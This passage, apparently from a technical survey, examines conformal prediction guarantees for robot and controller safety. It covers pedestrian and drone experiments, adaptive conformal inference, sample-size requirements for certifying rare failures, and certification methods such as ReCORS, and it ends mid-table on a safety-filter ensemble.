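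The pedestrian experiment is a better test because the pedestrian reacts strongly to the car. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, and moves faster when the car is closer, but the predictor assumes a constant walking speed. The car plans 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each and has to stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. Each round has 1,000 runs, and the coverage target is 90%.

| Method | New quantile each round | Margin for policy change | Coverage of the pedestrian's path |
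|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, implicit | Yes | Yes, by search | At or above target |
| Robust, explicit | Yes | Yes, by formula | At or above target |
| Naive | Yes | No | Near zero in early rounds, then recovers |
| One-time | No, keeps the first | Yes | Near zero |
| Split | No, uses runs without interaction | No | Near zero |

The naive method probably fails because the first policy is very cautious. The car stays far from the pedestrian, who hardly reacts, so the errors are small. The next policy therefore uses a small radius and passes much closer, which makes the pedestrian move away from the predicted path. After several rounds the policy changes less, so the latest quantile is again a good estimate of the next round's error quantile.

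Both robust versions settled at a radius of about 0.78 metres. The one-time and split methods used about 0.54 metres and had lower planning costs, but their regions almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. The one-time method failed despite its margin for policy change, which shows that the quantile has to come from the latest policy.

The 2026 version applies the same idea to feedback controllers, with the model's largest velocity error in a run as the score. In the maze described earlier, neither calibrating once nor naive recalibration reached the 90% target. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' robust update, with κ = 0.3, covered 99.8% of runs there, and the margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within roughly two rounds. Coverage so far above the target suggests that the margin was larger than necessary.

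The confidence level applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, as in the maze, the union bound gives no assurance that every round meets the target. For 95% confidence over all 20 rounds, δ would have to be 0.0025. The formula for the stricter quantile then needs at least 300 runs per round, but the maze experiment had 200.

### Does the radius settle?

The radius should approach a value r* at which the true error quantile under the resulting policy equals r*. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to r* by at most 2κ/(1−κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3, so only then does the theorem guarantee that the distance shrinks. The quadcopter run used κ = 0.6, which gives a factor of 3, so the theorem does not explain why its radius settled.

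The proof offers an explanation, because the factor 2κ/(1−κ) applies only when the radius grows. When the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1 and equals 0.75 in the quadcopter run.

With exact quantiles, this is enough for convergence. Suppose the current radius is r* + e, with e > 0. The true quantile under the current policy then lies within κe of r*, so the next radius is between r* and r* + 2κe/(1+κ). The radius never drops below r*, and every later update also shrinks it. If the first radius is too small, one update brings it to r* or above, and the same argument applies from there. The condition κ < 1/3 is therefore unnecessary when there is no sampling error.

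With sampling error, a large κ makes the radius less stable. Suppose the radius is 1 metre and an unlucky sample gives a quantile of 1.05 metres. With κ = 0.6, the radius rises to 1.125 metres, an increase of 2.5 times the difference between the quantile and the radius. If the quantile is too low instead, the radius falls by only 0.6 times the difference. The radius therefore tends to fluctuate somewhat above r*, which harms performance more than safety.

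Safety in each round depends on whether κ, or β_T in the implicit version, is large enough, not on convergence. If the true κ in the quadcopter run had been 2, the first update would have required a radius of 5.77 metres instead of 3.82. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do not derive the value of 0.6 from the drones' dynamics.

### How large the sensitivity constants are

In principle, β_T follows from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Let L_Xx and L_Xu limit how the car's next position depends on its current position and action. Let L_Yy, L_Yx and L_Yu limit how the pedestrian's next position depends on their own position, the car's position and the car's action. Adding up the effects over T steps gives

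β_T = (L_Yx A_T + L_Yu)(1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(T−1)), where A_T = L_Xu(1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^(T−1)).

If L_Yy is above 1, this grows exponentially with the horizon. The version for feedback controllers has the same problem.

The pedestrian simulation is simple enough that the formula can be evaluated directly. The car's action is its velocity, and each step moves the car by 0.1 times that velocity, so L_Xx = 1, L_Xu = 0.1 and A₅₀ = 5. As long as the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, the pedestrian's reaction gives L_Yx ≈ 0.076, L_Yy ≈ 1.076 and L_Yu = 0. These values give β₅₀ ≈ 190, which means that, according to the bound, changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second could move the pedestrian by 190 metres within five seconds. But the car can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 metre per second, so the pedestrian's positions in two versions of the same run can differ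 by at most 10 metres. For a horizon of 100 steps, β_T exceeds 15,000. If the car and the pedestrian could come arbitrarily close, no finite constant would exist, because the direction of the push could reverse abruptly.

The constant L_U can also be infinite. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that it is finite when the planning problem is convex and has a unique solution for every radius, but obstacle avoidance is usually not convex. A slightly larger radius can close the gap on a pedestrian's left, so the best plan suddenly passes on the right. The implicit version handles such jumps better because it uses the measured change in policy, but it still needs β_T.

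Nobody knows the Lipschitz constants for a real pedestrian in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivities by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change between any two. If the estimate is at least the true maximum with confidence 1−δ_β, the overall confidence falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β. But the steepest change among the tested radii can be smaller than the true maximum, so justifying the confidence 1−δ_β requires further assumptions about how densely the tested radii cover the range.

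The tests also have to include policies with small radii, where the car passes close to the pedestrian. Running these with real people would be dangerous, because the estimate is supposed to establish whether they are safe. A simulator avoids the danger, but then the guarantee depends on whether simulated pedestrians react at least as strongly as real ones.

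## Adaptive conformal inference and long-run coverage

All the corrections so far require some knowledge of the data or the shift, such as a mixing rate, a likelihood ratio or a sensitivity constant. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduces adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which requires no such knowledge. ACI checks whether each prediction set contained the outcome, then widens or shrinks the next set. However, it guarantees only long-run coverage, the fraction of time steps over a long sequence at which the set contained the outcome.

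### The update and its proof

ACI replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level α_t that changes at every step. The set at step t contains all outcomes whose score is at most the (1−α_t)-quantile of past scores. Let err_t be 1 if the set misses the outcome and 0 if it contains it. The next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a covered outcome raises it by 0.0005. Nine covered outcomes therefore balance one miss. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

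The long-run guarantee takes three steps to prove.

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. One update moves it by less than γ. Below 0 the set contains everything, so there is no miss and the level rises. Above 1 the set is empty, so there is a miss and the level falls.
2. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Solving for the miss rate and using the limits from step 1 gives

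|number of misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.18 at T = 1,000 and 0.018 at T = 10,000. Most of this allowance is for miss rates below α. The same proof shows that the number of misses exceeds αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21 here. The miss rate is therefore at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

The proof needs no assumption about the data because it depends only on the number of misses. The working level tracks allowed misses minus actual ones, and the two extreme sets keep it bounded. The coverage bound therefore holds even if the world model is useless, the steps are correlated, and an adversary chooses the outcomes after seeing the sets. It also holds when the controller uses the margin to choose its actions, the feedback that invalidated ordinary calibration.

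### What long-run coverage allows

A method that returns the full set on nine steps out of ten and the empty set on the tenth meets a 90% long-run coverage target exactly on any data, even though its sets give no information about the next state.

ACI behaves almost like this if the step size is large. With γ = 10 and a starting level of 0.1, the first set is an ordinary 90% set. If it covers the outcome, the level rises to 1.1 and the next set is empty. The resulting miss lowers the level to −7.9, and the next eight sets contain everything before the cycle restarts. If the ordinary set misses instead, nine full sets follow. Either way, there is exactly one miss in every ten steps. The bound at T = 1,000 is 0.1 percentage points for γ = 10 and 18 for γ = 0.005, so the guarantee is much tighter for γ = 10 even though that setting is worse for a planner.

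Prediction sets can achieve their target long-run coverage and still fail whenever a rare danger occurs. Suppose a gust of wind hits a drone on one step in a hundred and causes larger errors than any calm step. Sets that miss every gust and 9% of the calm steps still have a coverage of about 90%. ACI tends towards this behaviour because the 90% quantile of past errors lies below the gust errors. A miss during a gust widens the sets for the calm steps that follow, and by the next gust the effect has usually faded.

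The misses may also be consecutive. Starting from a level of 0.1 with γ = 0.005, ACI can miss 23 times in a row (about half a second at 50 steps per second) before it returns a full set. If a long stretch with few misses has raised the level to about 1, ACI can miss 223 times in a row (more than four seconds).

A stronger guarantee, for individual steps, would require assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that without any, coverage at a given time requires infinite prediction sets.

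### Correction after the miss

ACI widens its sets in response to misses, so it adapts to larger errors only after some extra misses. Suppose a robot drives onto ice and its Gaussian prediction errors double in size, while the calibration scores stay fixed. The sets regain 90% coverage only when the working level has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.001. By step 2 of the proof, with γ = 0.005 this takes about 0.099/0.005, or 20, misses beyond the normal rate. With γ = 0.05 it takes only two, but three misses in a row on ordinary data would then produce an infinite set. With either value, the sets widen too late to prevent a collision that happens on the first miss.

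A planner cannot keep an infinite distance from an obstacle. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore caps the region at the largest physically possible error, given how fast an obstacle can accelerate. If the cap is correct, the capped region always contains the obstacle and the proof still holds.

In practice, the working level is also kept between 0 and 1, which can reduce coverage. Raising a negative level to 0 discards part of the correction for earlier misses. In the worst case, the level then alternates between 0, where the set covers the outcome, and γα, where it misses. If there are enough past scores for the set at level γα to be finite, half of all steps could be misses.

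A robot that predicts τ steps ahead learns only τ steps later whether a set was correct. When the level falls below 0, the outcomes of up to τ−1 earlier sets are still unknown, and all of those sets may miss. The number of excess misses can therefore reach about α₁/γ + τ. For predictions 50 steps ahead, this raises the limit from 21 to 70.

Dixit and colleagues avoid the wait by comparing each new observation with the prediction made τ steps earlier and updating immediately. However, the planner places the resulting region around the newest prediction, whose error is still unknown. For τ > 1, the long-run bound therefore applies to regions paired with earlier predictions, not to the pairs the planner uses. The pairings are the same when τ = 1, and the safety theorem uses only one-step regions.

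### Choosing the step size

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, taking quantiles from the last 1,250 trading days. ACI performed well on all 12. They show results for four on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%. Short failures can go unnoticed in windows this long, since 21 consecutive misses, about a month of trading, lower coverage over 500 days by only about four percentage points.

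The theory behind ACI suggests a step size proportional to the square root of the rate of drift, but this rate is usually unknown and may change. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, propose DtACI, which runs several copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. It averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that performed well recently. In a simulation where the data began to jump and later became calm again, DtACI changed its step size quickly, while an earlier method that gives old and recent performance similar weight reacted slowly.

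DtACI also has a guarantee for every stretch of a chosen length I. The average squared distance between the working level and the ideal level is of the order

√(log(I)/I) + √(V/I),

where V is the total movement of the ideal level during the stretch. The bound requires an assumption on how the scores are distributed. It is also loose. For I = 500, the length used in the experiments, the first term is about 0.11 before constants. This corresponds to a distance of 0.33 in the level, more than three times a target miss rate of 0.1.

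DtACI gains its local guarantee by weakening the long-run one. With constant tuning parameters, its long-run coverage can differ slightly from the target, although the difference was negligible in the examples that Gibbs and Candès examined. Letting the parameters shrink to zero restores exact long-run coverage but makes the method slower to react to changes in the data.

Bastani and colleagues objected that ACI may reach its target only because overly wide sets offset overly narrow ones. Their method, MVP, also requires the correct miss rate among the steps that used each level. This rules out alternating between full and empty sets, but MVP could still miss every gust. In the simulations with DtACI, MVP performed well on stationary data but did not follow local changes.

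### Updating the threshold directly

Conformal PID control changes the threshold q_t itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

If η is 1 centimetre and α is 0.1, the margin grows by 9 millimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 millimetre after a covered step. If the scores lie between 0 and B, a similar proof bounds the long-run error by (B + η)/(ηT). The engineer does not need to know B to run the method. With large step sizes on Amazon's share price, both this update and ACI kept coverage close to the target, but ACI did so by often returning infinite sets.

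The direct update has no such emergency response, so if a robot's errors suddenly rise from 5 to 50 centimetres, the margin reaches the new level only after 50 consecutive misses.

The method is named after PID controllers, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the trend. Its first part is the threshold update. The second widens the sets sharply when too many misses have accumulated, which extends the guarantee to unbounded scores but can bring back infinite sets. The third is a scorecaster, a second model that predicts the next error quantile and can widen the set before a miss occurs, for example ahead of a fast movement. Long-run coverage holds even if the scorecaster predicts poorly, although poor predictions can make the sets larger and less stable.

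Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the 80% intervals of the official US ensemble missed the actual number of deaths in 8 of 10 weeks. PID control missed it in only 3, because its scorecaster had learned from the ensemble's errors in other states. This raised coverage from 20% to 70%, still below the 80% target.

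### Recomputing old errors

The methods above usually do not update old scores. If a model has since learned from new data, its old errors may be much larger than its current ones, which makes the prediction sets too wide. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution*, recompute every error in the calibration window whenever a new outcome arrives. They predict each past point with the current model fitted without that point.

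Refitting the model for every point would generally be far too slow. For kernel ridge regression and similar methods, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, a formula gives all the leave-one-out errors at once. The computation per step then grows with the square of the window length instead of its fourth power.

In a simulated linear model whose coefficients changed abruptly, the adjusted method covered 90.5% of outcomes with an average interval width of 2.89. The same regression without adjustment covered 95.5% with a width of 4.13. Part of the 30% reduction in width comes from removing the excess coverage. The adjusted method has the same long-run guarantee as the ACI-type update used with it. As printed, the method returns the empty set when the level falls below 0, which would break the proof, but the two extreme cases are presumably swapped by mistake. Recomputing errors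 does not help with a frozen world model, because its old predictions would not change, and the fast formula does not apply to a neural network in training.

### The cost on steady data

A constant step size also causes problems when the data distribution does not change. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a constant step size, the threshold does not converge on independent data from a single distribution. If α is rational, the method returns sets with 100% coverage infinitely often and sets with 0% coverage infinitely often.

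An event that happens infinitely often can still be extremely rare. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, so the correct threshold is 0.9. Starting from there, three misses in a row would raise the threshold above 1, and the probability of this is about 1 in 18,000. The probability of the threshold falling from 0.9 to 0 without a miss is about 10⁻⁸⁵. In practice, the smaller fluctuations around the correct threshold matter more.

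These fluctuations can make a method look better than it is, because overcorrecting for past misses can steady its rolling coverage. In experiments on electricity demand and on images, coverage over windows of 1,000 steps was steadier with a constant step size than with the best fixed threshold. After a chance run of misses, the constant-step method returned an overly wide set that was certain to cover the next outcome.

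Step sizes that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t make the threshold converge to the correct value on independent data. The long-run bound becomes (B + η₁)/(η_T T), where η_T is the step size at time T. With B = 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), the bound is 5 percentage points at T = 10,000, compared with 0.2 for a constant step of 0.05. Smaller steps also make the threshold adapt slowly to a sudden change. An engineer can reset the step size to a larger value after detecting a change, but every reset weakens the bound.

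Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, determine how much of this cost is unavoidable. They require the miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of α at every time T and for every data sequence. A larger β is a stricter requirement. They then assume that the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution, and compare the method with an ideal predictor that knows this distribution. The cost is the expected number of steps at which exactly one of the two sets contains the outcome. For the best possible method, the worst-case cost grows like

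T^max{1/2, β}.

Learning the distribution from data already adds a loss of about √T, so the requirement changes the growth rate exactly when β exceeds 1/2. This threshold comes from chance variation in the number of misses. With α = 0.1, the ideal predictor's number of misses over 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 30. For κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the requirement allows a deviation of 315 misses, so it almost never matters. For β = 0.7 it allows only 8, so the method must keep departing from the ideal sets to offset chance variation.

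ACI with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where every method disagrees with the ideal predictor on a fixed share of the T steps, however large T is. For β strictly between 0 and 1, ACI can meet the requirement with a shrinking step size, but under mild conditions on the scores its number of disagreements grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is more than necessary. At β = 1/2 this is T^0.75 instead of T^0.5, a factor of 10 at T = 10,000, ignoring constants.

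The method that achieves the best rate is ordinary split conformal prediction with an override. The override returns the full set if a miss at the next step would break the requirement, and the empty set if a covered outcome would break it. The method therefore still produces the useless sets from the earlier example, though rarely when β is below 1/2.

Gui and colleagues also allow separate limits on too many and too few misses, and the looser limit determines the growth rate. A safety engineer has no reason to force misses, so dropping the limit on too few allows strict control of excess misses without worsening the growth rate.

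### A drone and a frisbee

The planner of Lindemann and colleagues, described earlier, assumes that the robot does not affect how pedestrians move. Dixit and colleagues use ACI to drop this assumption. Their planner also replans at every step, but it adapts the regions it avoids to recent prediction errors.

Their theorem states that if the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over T steps, is at least

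1 − δ − (δ₁ + γ)/(γT),

where δ is the target miss rate and δ₁ the initial working level. The conditions are hard to meet together. The coverage proof relies on very large regions after repeated misses, and these are the regions most likely to leave the planner without a feasible plan.

In simulations, a drone had to avoid a frisbee thrown at it from various positions. The predictor was linear, although the frisbee's flight is nonlinear. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked 10 steps ahead. It used a version of ACI that combines several step sizes. The table compares this method with two others over 1,000 simulations at δ = 0.025.

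| Uncertainty method | Feasible runs | Successful avoidance in feasible runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

The adaptive regions let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, so they were less conservative. But the planner failed to find a plan in 16.2% of runs, and the theorem does not cover those. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. With the Kalman filter, which assumes Gaussian errors, the planner found a plan more often and had no collisions in the runs where it did.

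Even in feasible runs, the theorem does not limit the collision rate to 2.5%. Suppose a throw lasts three seconds, or 60 steps, and the planner uses a single step size of 0.005. The last term is then 0.1, and the guaranteed average safety is 87.5%, which allows 7.5 unsafe steps per throw. Even without the last term, the theorem would allow 1.5 unsafe steps per throw, so the drone could be hit in every run without contradicting it. The policy-update method of the previous section, in contrast, bounds the share of whole runs in which an error exceeds the margin.

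### Calibrating decisions instead of predictions

ACI widens its sets after any miss, even one that involves a pedestrian far from the robot's path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the robot's behaviour directly. A parameter λ sets how aggressive its decisions are, and each decision has a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1. The update is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

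where ε is the tolerated average loss. A high loss makes the next decision more cautious.

Full prediction sets never miss, but a robot may have no action that is always safe. The theorem therefore assumes that the decisions are eventually safe. This means that there is a value λ_safe such that keeping λ at or below it for K steps brings the average loss over those steps to at most ε, whatever the surroundings do. Then, after t ≥ K steps,

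average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The proof again sums the updates. *Conformal Decision Theory* tests the method on a recorded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, in which a simulated robot crosses a busy part of a university campus. The loss is the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target is an average distance of at least 2 metres. The table shows most of the settings tested.

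| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| ACI prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
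| Very cautious | – | Never | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step size, the conformal controller avoided collisions and was faster than ACI, which collided at all three step sizes tried. The result is promising, but it comes from a single scene with recorded pedestrians who could not react to the robot.

The theorem does not explain the difference. Every planner in the table kept an average distance above 2 metres, including the one that ignored people and came within 16 centimetres of someone. In the average, time spent far from everyone offsets a near miss. The assumption of eventual safety is also doubtful in a crowd. Lekeufack and colleagues report that pedestrians sometimes ran into the robot when large ACI regions forced it to stop.

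*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) combines the same update with control barrier functions for several robots that share a space. Its theorem also assumes eventual safety and bounds only the average loss over time, so isolated failures are still possible.

An average is the right quantity to control when each failure does little harm but losses accumulate. In another simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt, λ is the belt's speed, and the loss is the share of failed grasps. The controller was given no model of how speed affected failures. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, it kept the average failure rate within the 5% target and performed as well as a controller given the correct speed from the start.

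## Is the surviving guarantee strong enough to verify safety?

A safety engineer would like to claim something like this: with 95% confidence, the robot violates its safety constraint in at most one of 1,000 episodes. A coverage guarantee supports such a claim only if it meets five needs:

- It covers the whole trajectory, because a single bad step can cause a collision.
- It holds for the deployment policy.
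- It allows only a small failure probability.
- It holds for the calibration set in hand, because the engineer calibrates once.
- It holds in the states that matter, such as on ice or close to people.

*SentryVLA* (2026) uses a conformal score to choose among candidate actions for a robot. Its guarantee applies to one sampled action and, as the paper notes, does not extend to the action the system then selects or to a whole trajectory. In closed loop, the paper treats the score only as an empirical warning signal.

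### What each method delivers

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Averaged over | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode calibration | Calibration and deployment episodes are exchangeable | All steps covered with probability 1−α | Calibration sets and episodes | Trajectory; policy, if frozen first; calibration set, at a stricter level |
| Mixing bounds | Stationary run, dependence fades at a known rate | Next step or short window covered, with a bounded loss | Calibration records and test steps | Trajectory, for short windows |
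| Likelihood-ratio weights | Known weights, overlap, unchanged mechanism | Next step covered | Calibration sets and deployment inputs | Policy |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | Safe policy with random actions, unchanged contexts, stable choice of β | Expected loss close to α | Calibration sets and contexts | Policy |
| Fixed weights | Scores drift by a limited amount | Next step covered, with a bounded loss | Calibration sets and test steps | Policy, if the shift is small |
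| Balls of distributions | Known limit on the shift | Coverage for every distribution in the ball | Calibration sets and episodes | Trajectory; policy, if its errors stay in the ball |
| Margin for policy change | Known sensitivity to the policy | At least 1−α of runs covered, with confidence 1−δ | Runs of the new policy | Trajectory, policy, calibration set |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None on the data | Long-run miss rate close to α | Time steps | Policy, calibration set |

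No method in the table guarantees coverage in the states that matter for safety. Adaptive conformal inference has the weakest assumptions, but its long-run guarantee can hold even if every miss occurs during a rare gust of wind. The margin for policy change meets the most needs, but it depends on a sensitivity constant that nobody knows for real pedestrians. Whether a method can reach a small failure probability depends mainly on the amount of data.

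### The price of one failure in a thousand

A failure probability of 0.001 per episode is not especially strict, since a robot that runs 100 episodes a day would fail about once every ten days. The table shows how many independent episodes of the deployment policy an engineer needs to support different claims at this level.

| Claim | Episodes | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | 999 | 5.6 hours |
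| 95% confidence, no failure observed | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 95% confidence, one failure observed | about 4,740 | 26 hours |
| 95% confidence, Hoeffding-type correction | about 1.5 million | 347 days |

With 999 calibration episodes, the threshold is the largest error among them. Coverage averages 99.9% over calibration sets, but the engineer's own set has a 37% chance of giving less than that.

The second row follows from 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the true failure rate were 0.001 or more, the probability that all 2,995 episodes succeed would be at most 5%. The number of episodes is the same whether the engineer counts safety violations directly or uses the largest prediction error as a margin.

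This test is hard to pass because a controller needs a true failure rate of about one in 28,000 episodes to have a 90% chance of showing no failures. Repeating the test after each modification also lowers the confidence that a pass provides. If an engineer tests 14 controllers that all fail just over once in 1,000 episodes, there is about a 50% chance that at least one passes.

The Hoeffding-type correction is the formula for calibration-conditional coverage from the first section. It allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which is about 250 times the variance of an event with probability 0.001. The exact binomial calculation doesn't assume this worst case and needs fewer episodes, so the Hoeffding-type correction alone doesn't justify collecting 1.5 million.

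After reweighting, an episode from an old policy is worth less than one from the new policy. For the two car controllers that accelerate with probability 0.5 and 0.6, the effective fraction was 14% for episodes of 50 steps. As a rule of thumb, 999 effective episodes then require about 7,100 real ones, 2,995 require 21,300 and 1.5 million require 10.6 million. For episodes of 200 steps, the 7,100 rises to 2.5 million and the 21,300 to 7.6 million. If the new controller is safe enough to run, running it for 17 hours is far less work.

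### Why no useful method covers every state

All these numbers describe coverage averaged over initial states. Coverage at each individual state would be much better, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why it is unattainable in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They restate an earlier theorem that if a method guarantees 1−α coverage at almost every input, for every data distribution, then its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has probability zero by itself. In a continuous state space, that usually means every state.

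The reason is that finite data cannot rule out a surprise in a very small region:

1. Take a state x and a region around it so small that all n data points will almost certainly miss it.
2. Imagine a second system that behaves identically outside this region but jumps to some distant state y inside it.
3. The data look the same for both systems, so the method returns the same set at x.
4. To be valid for the second system, this set must contain y with probability of about 1−α. Since y could be anywhere, the expected size of the set is infinite.

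A method can comply only by returning trivial sets, for example every possible state with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise. A smoothness assumption would rule out the jump in step 2, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

One compromise is to require 1−α coverage in every region with probability at least δ. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this when calibrated to the stricter level 1−αδ, because even if all its misses fall in one region of probability δ, the miss rate there is at most αδ/δ = α. For 90% coverage in every region that contains at least 1% of inputs, the engineer calibrates for 99.9%. With Gaussian errors of constant variance, the resulting sets are twice as wide as sets calibrated for 90%. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better.

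Restricting the shape of the regions reduces the amount of data needed. If coverage has to hold only over balls or half-spaces, a robot with 12 state variables needs far less data than the general result suggests. Barber and colleagues give a method that computes a threshold for every sufficiently probable region containing x and uses the largest threshold. But the data requirement grows with the dimension of the input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions. With up to 6,143 such images as data points, coverage over all balls of probability δ is no easier to guarantee than coverage over arbitrary regions, if the pixel values have a continuous distribution and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data.

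### Coverage for chosen groups

Engineers often know which situations worry them, so they can choose a few groups in advance. If the groups do not overlap, calibrating each one separately is enough, as Marques and Berenson do.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow the groups to overlap, such as "on ice" and "turning sharply". Their threshold is a sum of adjustments, one for each group that contains the input. With independent data, coverage within each group G is at least 1−α and at most

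1 − α + (number of groups)/((n+1) × P(G)).

With ten groups and 1,000 calibration points, the allowance for a group containing 5% of inputs is 20 percentage points. At a 90% target, this puts the upper limit on coverage at 110%, which is uninformative. With 10,000 points, the allowance falls to two percentage points. A randomised version has exactly 1−α coverage in every group.

Group-wise coverage also protects against some policy changes. If sets cover 90% of transitions on asphalt and 90% on ice, they cover 90% on any mix of the two. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to any chosen finite-dimensional family of covariate shifts, and the engineer does not need to know which shift in the family will occur. However, the distribution within each group must stay the same. A faster controller may drive differently on ice, and then the guarantee for ice no longer applies.

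For a safety claim, the groups should consist of whole episodes. An engineer could select the calibration episodes in which the robot came near a person and score each by its largest error while the robot was near. With a frozen policy, the resulting margin holds in at least 1−α of future episodes that include such an encounter. Calibrating each group separately works even when the groups depend on the outcome, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups. But if only 2% of episodes include an encounter, collecting the 999 needed for a failure level of 0.001 requires about 50,000 episodes.

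### Conformal reachability

ReCORS, the system developed by Ma and colleagues, trains a world model and a policy together. A verifier, a program that checks neural networks, runs the reachability check described earlier. The world model's training gives extra weight to the state variables that matter for safety. A second network predicts the error bounds, so training can penalise policies whose predicted states become unsafe when widened by those bounds. The horizon starts short and grows during training.

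After training, they calibrate trajectory tubes on 1,000 new trajectories, with α = 0.1, and use 100 of these to choose the weights of the maximum score. They then draw N = 2,000 further initial states and count how many have a tube that avoids all unsafe states. If a fraction v̂ pass, the theorem gives

probability of a safe trajectory ≥ (v̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1−α) × (1−δ).

With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.03. Even if all 2,000 initial states pass, the certified probability of safety is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83%. The certificate therefore allows a failure rate of up to 17%, 170 times the rate in the opening claim.

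The theorem also assumes a coverage guarantee for every fixed initial state. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over initial states, and by the impossibility result above, no distribution-free method can do better with finite sets if the initial states vary continuously. The argument is easy to repair, because a violation can occur only if the initial state fails the check or the real trajectory leaves the tube. The engineer can therefore add the probabilities of these two events to bound the probability of a violation. If all 2,000 states pass, the engineer can certify about 85% safety with at least 90% confidence, after an allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

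If the three losses in the printed formula share the allowance of 0.001 equally, reaching 99.9% would require running the verifier on about 39 million initial states (N), which takes only computing time. It would also require at least 2,999 calibration trajectories, which have to come from the real system.

In simulations of seven control tasks, ReCORS usually extended the horizon over which safety could be certified. For a cart balancing a pole, it gave a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other training methods gave one beyond 20 steps, or one second. On two drone tasks, two of the other methods also did well, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost in place. ReCORS policies rarely violated the constraints even in runs much longer than the verifier could handle, which suggests that the certificates are pessimistic.

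### A certified switching policy

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) certifies a policy by running it. A nominal controller drives a simulated car along a highway and ignores the two other vehicles. A safety filter predicts the next state under this controller and estimates the smallest safety margin that a learned backup policy could maintain from there. If the estimate is too low, the backup policy takes over.

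Phase 1 of the method uses conformal prediction to measure how much the filter overestimates the margin, then subtracts a correction from the filter's estimates. This correction changes the policy, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge, so phase 2 freezes the corrected policy, runs it from N new initial states and counts the runs with a violation (k).

The experiment tested five separately trained filters and an ensemble that switched to whichever backup policy looked safest. The table shows the violations in 50 runs of each, with α = 0.06.

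| Controller | Correction | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | – | 46% |
| Filter 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Filter 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Filter 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Filter 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Filter 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble | – | 4% |

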